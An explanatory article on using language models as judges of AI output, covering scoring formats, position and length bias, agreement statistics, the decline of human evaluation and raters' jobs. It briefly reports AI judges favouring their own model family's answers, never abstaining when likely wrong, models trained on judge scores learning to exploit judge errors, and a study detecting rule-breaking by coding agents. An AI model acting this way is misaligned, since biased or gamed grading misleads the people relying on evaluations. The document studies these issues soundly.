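# AI judges in evaluation: their effect on human judgement and the biases they inherit

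## What an AI judge is and how its verdicts are checked

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades the output of an AI system. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Crowdworkers or experts used to do this grading, but human raters are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that an AI judge uses less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders need.

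Savings on that scale raise two concerns. People may stop reading the outputs themselves, or read them only after the judge's verdict has influenced their opinion. The judge may also have preferences from its training data that affect every grade it gives, and then the models developers train on those grades. How serious these concerns are depends on how the judge reaches its verdicts and how people can check that those verdicts are right.

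AI judges matter most for open-ended text, which has no answer key. Researchers first tried to automate this kind of grading with BLEU, which came from machine translation, and ROUGE, which came from summarisation. Both score a text by the words and short phrases it shares with a reference that a person wrote. These scores work poorly for conversation, because two good replies can share no words. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the model's reply is enthusiastic and mentions a film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of zero. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score had a correlation of about 0.36 with human ratings (1 would be a perfect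 match, 0 none), and on technical support chats there was no reliable correlation. When the human raters were split into two halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95 with each other. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later reported a correlation of −0.88 for one version of BLEU, which means that higher scores went with lower human ratings.

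### From question to score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for most later work, includes an example in which a user asks a chatbot about business etiquette in Japan. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answers with a list that includes bowing, handing over business cards with both hands, arriving a little early and dressing conservatively.

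A program sends the judge a prompt containing the question, the answer and instructions. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to assess the answer impartially, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation first, then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format. The program extracts each rating and averages them at the end. Zheng and colleagues' test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with a follow-up each, so every model's score is the mean of 160 ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge in 2023, GPT-4 itself averaged 8.99, GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94, and the small open model LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61.

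Sometimes the prompt also includes a reference answer, because a judge can misgrade a problem it is able to solve. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the total price of some books, which is $280. GPT-4 got this right when the researchers simply asked it. When it had to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the correct subtotals but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. Across ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve each problem separately beforehand and put that solution in the prompt.

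### Three formats

The procedure above is direct scoring, in which the judge gives a single answer a numerical score. It takes little compute, but the scores have no fixed reference point. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes, and that direct scoring can miss small differences between two good answers.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. For example, GPT-4 compared etiquette lists from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, and chose the GPT-3.5 list because it also covered dress and language. A model's overall score is its win rate. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 190 for twenty. Pairwise comparison also doesn't work when there is only one answer to grade, as Dev and colleagues point out.

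Rubric grading splits quality into separate criteria, and the judge marks each as met or not met. The criteria for the etiquette question might be that the answer mentions offering cards with both hands (weight 3), being punctual (weight 2) and addressing people by their titles (weight 1). The GPT-3.5 list meets only the first two. *Autorubric* (2026) divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight, so the list scores 5/6, or 0.83.

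With a rubric, people make part of the judgement themselves by deciding in advance what should count. How finely to divide the grading is less settled. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advised using a separate judge for each dimension of quality. But on four sets of expert-graded material, Dev and colleagues found that a judge given the whole marking guide in one prompt came closer to the experts than more elaborate set-ups that split the guide into sub-criteria. Their tasks ranged from school essays to biology, so the result is probably not specific to one subject, though they do not claim it is general.

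### What the verdicts are for

Researchers use these scores to rank models. In OpenAI's *FrontierScience* test (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 marked answers to each research problem against an expert-written rubric worth ten points. An answer needed at least seven points to count as a success, and the best models of the time succeeded on 25% of the problems.

Developers also use judges during training. The judge's score serves as a reward, so the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including outputs the judge overrates by mistake. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related use, in which the judge picks the best of several drafts before the user sees any of them.

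Companies also use AI judges to monitor their products. Descript, which sells video-editing software that includes an AI agent, used to grade the agent's work by hand. According to Anthropic, it switched to AI judges that apply criteria from its product team, with periodic human checks, and it runs the judges regularly to catch changes that break something that used to work.

### Noise and bias

A judge that rates the same answer 7 on one run and 8 on the next is noisy. Noise has no consistent direction, so over several hundred answers the errors roughly cancel and the average is about right. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so it doesn't cancel. If a judge adds half a point to every answer with bullet points, the average for those answers will be half a point too high no matter how many it rates. A larger test also shrinks the margin of error, which makes the wrong average look more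 reliable.

Running a judge repeatedly can show that its verdicts are noisy, but not that they are biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a self-agreement of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs. Yet when shown each pair of answers in both orders, it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an impartial judge would have picked each position 50% of the time.

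That is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. On the etiquette question, GPT-4 reversed its verdict when Zheng and colleagues put Vicuna's list first, and praised that list for its wider range of topics. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Using a rubric doesn't necessarily avoid the bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour score options at particular places in the list.

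Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by padding 23 answers that contained lists, repeating each item in different words. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

Some of these faults can be found without human ratings. Feng and colleagues gave judges six answers to each question and looked for verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and for circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges in their test, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Human raters given the same test were inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. But a consistent judge can still be a bad one, since a judge that always picked the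 longer answer would pass perfectly.

### The 2023 comparison with people

Researchers check whether an AI judge is accurate, and not just consistent, by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. AI judges gained credibility from the comparison in the MT-Bench paper, for which Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

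Those figures exclude ties. With ties included, they drop to 66% and 63%. The researchers also counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% excludes the comparisons in which position bias decided the outcome. That left 859 of 1,343 comparisons. Agreement also varied with how closely matched the models were, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

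The study showed that on clear-cut comparisons, GPT-4's choices in 2023 were about as close to a typical rater's as another rater's would be. Its 85% against the human 81% does not show that it judged better than people, because any judge that tends to side with the majority will beat the human figure. The paper's appendix explains this with three raters who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, which gives 33%, while a judge that votes A agrees with two raters out of three. Newer judges fall in much the same range on these questions, between 79% and 85% in the tests by Norman and colleagues.

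### Ways to measure agreement

All of these figures are percentage agreement, the share of items on which the AI judge and the person give the same verdict. This measure is easy to understand and suits pairwise choices.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the person's. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that gives every answer two points more than a person does has a correlation of 1 even though their scores never match. This offset is harmless when ranking models, but it is a serious problem if a team releases a product whenever the score reaches 7.

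Percentage agreement has a different weakness when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each review the same 100 answers. Each accepts 90, including 82 that both accept.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Person rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But two raters who each accepted 90% at random, without reading anything, would both accept 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

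kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.11 is very poor. It is this low because the judge rejected only two of the ten answers the person rejected, as the table shows. A judge that accepted every answer would have a higher percentage agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

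*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with this kind of gap, where raw agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59. For comparison, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between human annotators, and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one verdict is rare. In the example above, if the judge had caught four of the ten bad answers instead of two, and still accepted 90 in all, kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Because two answers can change kappa this much, it needs a larger sample. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which used judges to spot rule-breaking by coding agents, reported some kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement, and attributed most of them to violations being rare. The full table of counts is more informative than either kappa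 or raw agreement.

Percentage agreement and kappa are also comparable only when they cover the same items. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because if the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

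Whatever the measure, a judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same items, computed kappa for each of the ten pairs, and compared the judge's kappa with that range. For ordered scores it used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than near misses. A kappa of 0.5 is poor if experts reach 0.9 with each other, but about as good as one can expect if they reach only 0.5. Even with this comparison, agreement can't reveal a bias that the judge and the raters share. If both favour long answers, both will overrate padded ones, and kappa will go up.

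## How far AI judges have replaced human evaluation

All the measures of agreement above depend on human ratings, which AI judges are meant to reduce the need for. It is hard to show with one number whether people have stopped producing those ratings, because a judge can replace people in several ways. Researchers may run fewer human evaluations. People may move from scoring answers to other evaluation tasks, such as writing the criteria that a judge applies. Or a team may collect a few human ratings just to check the judge, and let the judge grade everything else.

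Conference papers give fairly good evidence on how many human evaluations are done and whether AI judges are checked, since authors describe how they evaluated their systems. The evidence on people who rate AI output as a job comes mostly from news reports, which often mix what happened with what workers suspect.

### Human evaluation in research papers

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, collected 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025. Three open language models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether an AI judge had graded the output and whether people had. A fourth model checked the majority answer against the full text and could correct it. The researchers then excluded tasks such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, and kept the 30 most common tasks that produce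 ordinary prose, which left 3,334 papers.

Yang and colleagues used language models to count the papers that used AI judges, which is slightly circular, but they also had eleven researchers label 110 of the papers by hand. The models' final answers matched the researchers' labels 95% of the time on AI judges and 90% on human evaluation. Nearly all the errors were false positives, so both counts are probably a little high.

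Fewer than 1% of the papers used an AI judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Over the six years, the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so AI judges are now more common than human evaluation. But AI judging rose by about 45 percentage points while human evaluation fell by eight, so most of the AI judging did not replace human evaluation, unless human evaluation would otherwise have grown a great deal.

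The pattern varies by task. Machine translation researchers hardly used AI judges until 2025. Only 26% of their papers included a human evaluation, because the field relies on automatic scores such as BLEU. In dialogue and summarisation, human evaluation dipped as AI judges spread after 2023, and in question answering it fell steeply. Yang and colleagues call this a "potential substitution effect".

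Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked at a narrower group, papers on long free-form text at five conferences from 2023 to 2025. They also used a majority vote of three language models to pick out the papers. Their counts for each conference add up to these yearly totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,314 | 2,810 | 4,048 |
| Papers on long-form text | 731 | 871 | 2,018 |
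| Of these, with human evaluation | 446 | 573 | 872 |
| Share of long-form papers | 61% | 66% | 43% |
| Share of all papers | 19% | 20% | 22% |

The share of papers on long-form text at these conferences that included a human evaluation fell by a third in 2025. The total number of papers on long-form text more than doubled that year, and most of the additional ones had no human raters. The number with a human evaluation still nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

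Some of that jump could come from the filter. When Mei and colleagues read 356 of the selected papers, only 284 were long-form studies with a human evaluation. If the filter let in more borderline papers in 2025, when research on almost every topic involved language models, the 43% would be too low. In both surveys, though, human evaluation held up through 2024, after AI judges had begun to spread, and fell in 2025.

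### Whether AI judges caused the decline

Yang and colleagues tested whether AI judges are replacing human evaluation. They used a regression, which estimates how one characteristic of a paper changes its chance of including a human evaluation when the other characteristics stay the same. A ratio above 1 means that papers with the characteristic are more likely to include one.

| Characteristic | Ratio | 95% interval |
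|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI judge | 1.28 | 1.16 to 1.41 |
| Published in 2024 rather than 2020 | 0.97 | 0.84 to 1.11 |
| Published in 2025 rather than 2020 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| On machine translation | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| On question answering | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.61 |

Papers with an AI judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than comparable papers without one. The raw counts show a similar pattern, with human raters in 64% of the papers with an AI judge and 48% of the rest. Yang and colleagues conclude that the growing use of AI judges is not replacing human evaluation, which fits poorly with their earlier remark about dialogue, summarisation and question answering.

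The conclusion is too strong, because the ratio compares different papers and can't show what the same researchers would have done without an AI judge. Imagine 100 papers, half of them from thorough teams. Before AI judges are available, 40 of the 50 thorough teams run a human evaluation, and so do ten of the other 50. When judges become available, only the thorough teams adopt them. All 50 do, and ten drop their human raters as a result. Now 30 of the 50 papers with a judge include a human evaluation, compared with ten of the 50 without. Papers with a judge are three times as likely to include human raters, even though judges reduced the number of papers with a human evaluation from 50 to 40.

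Checking the judge also pushes the ratio up, because a team that wants to show that its judge agrees with people has to recruit people. Of the 433 papers with both kinds of evaluation, 254 compared the judge's ratings with human ones. Some of those human ratings were probably collected only to check the judge.

The 2025 figure doesn't prove that AI judges are replacing human evaluation either. The upper end of its interval is only just below 1, and other things changed between 2020 and 2025. The conferences grew very quickly. ACL, one of the two largest in Yang and colleagues' survey, went from 864 main-conference papers in 2024 to 1,600 in 2025, and many of the additional papers may have come from groups with no budget for raters. The models also improved. In dialogue research, human raters now assess fluency and informativeness much less often, and Yang and colleagues think this is probably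 because current models do well on both.

Some AI judging also covers qualities that people seldom graded, so it adds to human evaluation more than it replaces it. In dialogue papers, AI judges often score helpfulness and the absence of toxic content, while the criteria most typical of human evaluation are engagingness and appropriateness.

AI judges seem most likely to have replaced human evaluation in question answering, where human evaluation fell furthest as AI judging rose. But answers in that field are often short, and researchers usually have a correct answer to compare them with, so the decline there is weak evidence of replacement in grading essays or advice. Neither survey followed the same research groups before and after they adopted AI judges, which would be a better test.

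### Human ratings as a check on the judge

Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' survey that used an AI judge, 254 (37.4%) reported a comparison with human ratings. Another 179 used both AI and human evaluation but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of these, the AI judge and the people had scored at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers had most of the data they needed to compare the two. The remaining 246 papers had no human evaluation.

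The 37.4% is approximate, because papers are often vague about whether they checked their judge. Two researchers who independently classified the same papers agreed only 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. A paper may also cite an earlier study's check instead of reporting its own. This is reasonable if the earlier study used the same judge model on similar material, but much less so if it tested GPT-4 on chatbot questions and the new paper uses its judge to grade medical summaries.

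Yang and colleagues also manually collected the results of the checks from 70 papers. AI judges' ratings of overall quality had a moderately high median correlation with people's ratings. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation was near or below 0.4 and varied widely between studies. Judges also matched people poorly on whether a text was useful for its task. A judge can therefore rank systems sensibly on overall quality but poorly on coherence.

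Judges may be able to recognise fluency despite the low correlations. If nearly every text is fluent, the remaining differences are tiny, and two careful people might also disagree about them. The median also combines different judges and tasks, many of them from before the strongest models of 2026. Even so, it shows that a judge with a good result for overall quality still needs to be checked on the specific criterion a paper reports.

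At EMNLP, another large conference on language processing, the share of papers in which people and an AI judge graded the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues describe the use of human ratings to check AI judges as rising, which fits the EMNLP figures over the whole period but not in the last year. The figures come from a language model's reading of the papers, so the size of the rise and fall is uncertain.

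### How good the human evaluations were

A decline in human evaluation would matter less if much of it was poor to begin with. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a reader would need to interpret or repeat a human evaluation, and looked for them in the 284 papers they had confirmed by hand. The median paper reported seven. The researchers expected most studies to need 15 or 16, since some items don't apply to every study, but only five papers reported more than 13.

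Nearly all the papers named the qualities that people graded, and 85% gave the number of outputs. Only about half included the instructions for raters or any reason for choosing those qualities. Fewer than half reported how well the raters agreed with each other. Just 9% gave a standard error, confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty.

Most of this is evidence of poor reporting, not necessarily of poor evaluation. A team may have trained its raters carefully and left that out to save space. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item and didn't judge whether the method was adequate. Their coding was also imperfect. On yes-or-no items, contributors matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

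Some of the findings point to weak design. Papers most commonly used three raters, and the median sample was 170 outputs. No paper reported a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Only 22% described any procedure for keeping the ratings consistent, such as training or a pilot study. Among papers that gave some background on their raters, 13% used their own authors, who know what result they are hoping for.

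With samples that small, two systems can look equally good because there were too few ratings to tell them apart. An AI judge can grade thousands of outputs, but Mei and colleagues saw no clear improvement in reporting among studies that used people to check an AI judge. A correlation of 0.7 with three unidentified raters, who followed unpublished instructions and may not have agreed with each other, is weak support for using the judge on its own.

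### What has happened to raters' jobs

The best-known case outside research is Google, which relies on contractors to rate, rewrite and test the responses of its chatbot, Gemini, and of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Many of them work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their jobs, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which is based on reporting by Wired. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project".

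Some workers feared they had trained their own replacement. Internal documents did suggest that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system to rate responses automatically. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, it wasn't clear whether the system was ready to do the raters' work.

Many of the workers instead believed that GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Super raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. The dispute was under way months before the layoffs. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a union's complaint to the US labour board that GlobalLogic had illegally stopped staff from discussing pay and had fired one of them for starting such conversations. According to the complaint, around 1,800 GlobalLogic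 employees rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. The layoffs and the plan for an automated rater are both well supported, but a causal link between them is still a suspicion.

Later job cuts are no clearer as evidence that AI judges have replaced human evaluators. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off more than 500 people, about a third of its data annotation team. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's messages suggested a shift towards specialist trainers, which would mean different people doing the work, and perhaps different work.

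In April 2026 Covalen, an Irish outsourcing firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, announced that around 700 jobs in Dublin were at risk, on top of 300 redundancies in late 2025. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks such announcements, links the cuts to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers. Meta was also planning to cut about a tenth of its own workforce. In a staff memo quoted by The Journal, it gave efficiency and the need to offset other investments as the reasons, and neither this explanation nor Eurofound's mentions AI grading.

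Nicholas Bennett, one of the 700, appears in The Star's *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026). He translated Japanese and French books for almost three decades, until machine translation improved so much that he ran out of work, and he joined Covalen's data annotation team in 2024. AI clearly ended his translation career, but the reasons given for the Covalen cuts don't establish that he lost his job there to AI as well.

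### Who still does the grading

AI companies are paying many people to write down what good work looks like. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows Katya, a former journalist who lost her work in content marketing to AI. She took a job through Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people worked on her project. For each task, which could take hours, they wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

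These lists of criteria are useful because most professional work has no automatic test. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether advertising copy is good. Once an expert has written the criteria, an AI judge can apply them to any number of answers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models.

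Writing criteria may be demanding and well paid, but it isn't secure work. The client cancelled Katya's project within days. Her next project was ordinary rating, scoring a chatbot's conversations with real users on tone and how well it followed instructions. So people haven't simply moved from scoring answers to writing criteria, and the same contractor may do both in a month.

OpenAI uses AI judges and human raters for different purposes. On its FrontierScience test, experts wrote the marking criteria and GPT-5 applied them. Hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate its replies, partly to make sure it doesn't flatter people or present itself as human. OpenAI's contractor projects can include more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). At Descript,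 a video-editing company, AI judges have taken over the routine grading. These examples cover particular tests and projects, so they don't show what share of any company's grading people still do.

Some of the ratings that companies buy as human may also come from AI. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work, and the people who review it are not even allowed to use Grammarly, a writing assistant. Yet one contractor told Cox that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that employers regularly fire people for it. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, because their instructions describe AI detection software as unreliable. They can miss careful users, so the number of firings is not a reliable measure of how common the practice is.

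If contractors pass off a chatbot's opinions as their own, a comparison between an AI judge and "human" ratings is partly a comparison between two language models, which could inflate agreement. Another of Cox's sources, who has worked for several AI companies, doesn't use AI but picks answers at random or deliberately chooses the worst one. That would make even an accurate judge look worse than it is.

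## How closely AI judges match human raters

Even when raters work honestly, how closely an AI judge matches them depends on how researchers set up the comparison, including the task, the criterion, who the raters were and how much the outputs differed in quality. People often quote the result as if it described the judge alone, as in "GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time".

Judges and human raters agree more easily when one answer is good and the other is terrible, as GPT-4 and the human raters did in the MT-Bench study. A sample in which almost every answer is good can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge on 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The judge marked every response as a faithful description, which matched the researchers' own labels on 102 responses and missed the three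 they considered inaccurate. Its agreement was 97%, but its kappa was 0.

### One judge and two groups of raters

How closely an AI judge matches human raters can depend greatly on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, showed this with SummEval, a public set of 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan used the open model Qwen2.5-32B as the judge and compared its scores with each group's ratings. Averaged over the four qualities, the judge's correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

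One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. From the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to one 64 times its size, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never got above about 0.05.

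Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which system had written the summary. For the experts, this was between 18% and 34%, depending on which quality they were rating. For the crowdworkers, it was about 1%, no more than chance would produce. Their ratings varied with the article instead, perhaps because some stories made every summary seem better. So although the crowdworkers agreed with each other, their ratings were no use for finding the best summarisation system.

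Expertise may not explain the gap, because the two groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores in the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The result also comes from one dataset and one family of older models. Narayanan looked at 13 datasets that researchers use to check AI judges, and only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual outputs. Most of the others lack two identifiable groups who rated the same items, or don't publish each group's ratings separately. This makes it hard to know how common such gaps are.

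### Differences between tasks and criteria

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison across tasks, covering 11 models of the GPT-4o generation and 20 datasets with human ratings. The last column below shows how well a single human rater matched the combined ratings of the group.

| What people rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
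|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Computer-generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translations (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot replies on set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o did as well as a single rater on some of these tasks and much worse on others. On safety, it agreed with people less often than would be expected by chance. Refusals can't fully explain this. Some models refused to grade sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random ratings, but random ratings pull kappa towards zero (chance-level agreement), not below it.

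On graded scales, all the models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts, the opposite of what Narayanan found. This is probably because the expert and non-expert ratings came largely from different datasets, so the non-experts may have had tasks that were easier to judge. Narayanan's comparison avoids this problem because both groups rated the same summaries, but it covers only one task.

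Newer judges' agreement with humans also varies between tasks. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 judges on three sets of questions about what follows from a short text. Average agreement with the human answers was 66% on the first set, 81% on the second and 91% on the third. Grok 4.6 had the lowest agreement of any judge on the first set and the highest on the third, so a judge's agreement with humans on one task doesn't reliably predict its agreement on a similar one.

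Agreement can also differ widely between criteria within a task, as it did for overall quality and coherence in the survey of conference papers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three AI judges grade chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". It is probably much easier to see whether a reply refers someone to help than whether it embellishes a delusion. A team mainly worried about embellishment would be wrong to rely on the overall kappa of 0.74.

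All the models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested matched human ratings better on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a problem because AI judges mostly grade machine-written text. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) found the same pattern in humanitarian situation reports. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on items from professionals' reports and 0.47 on items from AI-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's kappa fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. The study used only 50 items of each kind, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

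### Physicians and AI judges on medical questions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI judges with a panel of ten physicians. Five language models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. The physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. All ten rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions. The AI judges then did the same task, and both they and the physicians could see a reference answer.

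On the core set, pairs of physicians agreed with an average kappa of 0.61. Philipp and colleagues compared the judges with the majority of the panel, which is steadier than any one physician, so the right standard is how well each physician agreed with the majority of the other nine. That average kappa was 0.71. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 in March 2026, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini with 0.62. The small open model Gemma 3 4B was last with 0.33. If the standard had been 0.61, GPT-5.4 Mini would also have looked as good as a physician.

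Gemini 3 Flash was about as close to the consensus as a typical physician. However, the answers were only a word or a short term, so the result may not apply to longer medical advice.

Five of the judges had also answered the questions, which let Philipp and colleagues look for bias. Four of them marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often, by 4 points. Five of six comparisons between related models also showed favouritism. The baseline was other AI judges' verdicts, not the physicians', so the figures don't show how many of the extra "correct" marks were mistakes.

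The AI judges also rarely abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. The two weakest judges, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained most (on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers), but not much more often on hard questions than on easy ones. GPT-5 Nano abstained more as the questions got harder, but on only 1.4% of answers at the hardest level.

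Ideally, a judge would abstain when it was likely to be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the core answers and gave no warning on any of them. A hospital that planned to send the judge's doubtful cases to a physician would have had none to send.

The prompt may be part of the reason. Philipp and colleagues told the models to act as medical experts and to abstain only if they lacked medical expertise. They didn't test other instructions, or check whether the judges abstained on answers they would have got wrong. Abstention also affects the comparison of kappas, because the physicians' figure leaves out answers they didn't feel able to judge, whereas Gemini 3 Flash had to judge every answer. This makes Gemini's result slightly more impressive.

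### When human raters disagree

People can reasonably disagree about whether a piece of writing is clear or concise, whereas a medical term is usually right or wrong. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of software engineering ratings, which covered code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change to a program). Six people had rated each commit message from 0 to 4, and on nearly half of the messages their scores were at least two points apart.

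Researchers usually treat the median or majority of human ratings as the correct answer, which is easier for an AI judge to match than one person's rating. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with the majority of its annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, but warned that the comparison was uneven for this reason.

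He and colleagues corrected for this in much the same way as Philipp and colleagues, by comparing each rater with the median of the others. In this fairer comparison, the judges that had done best in the original studies (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large) all scored below the human raters overall.

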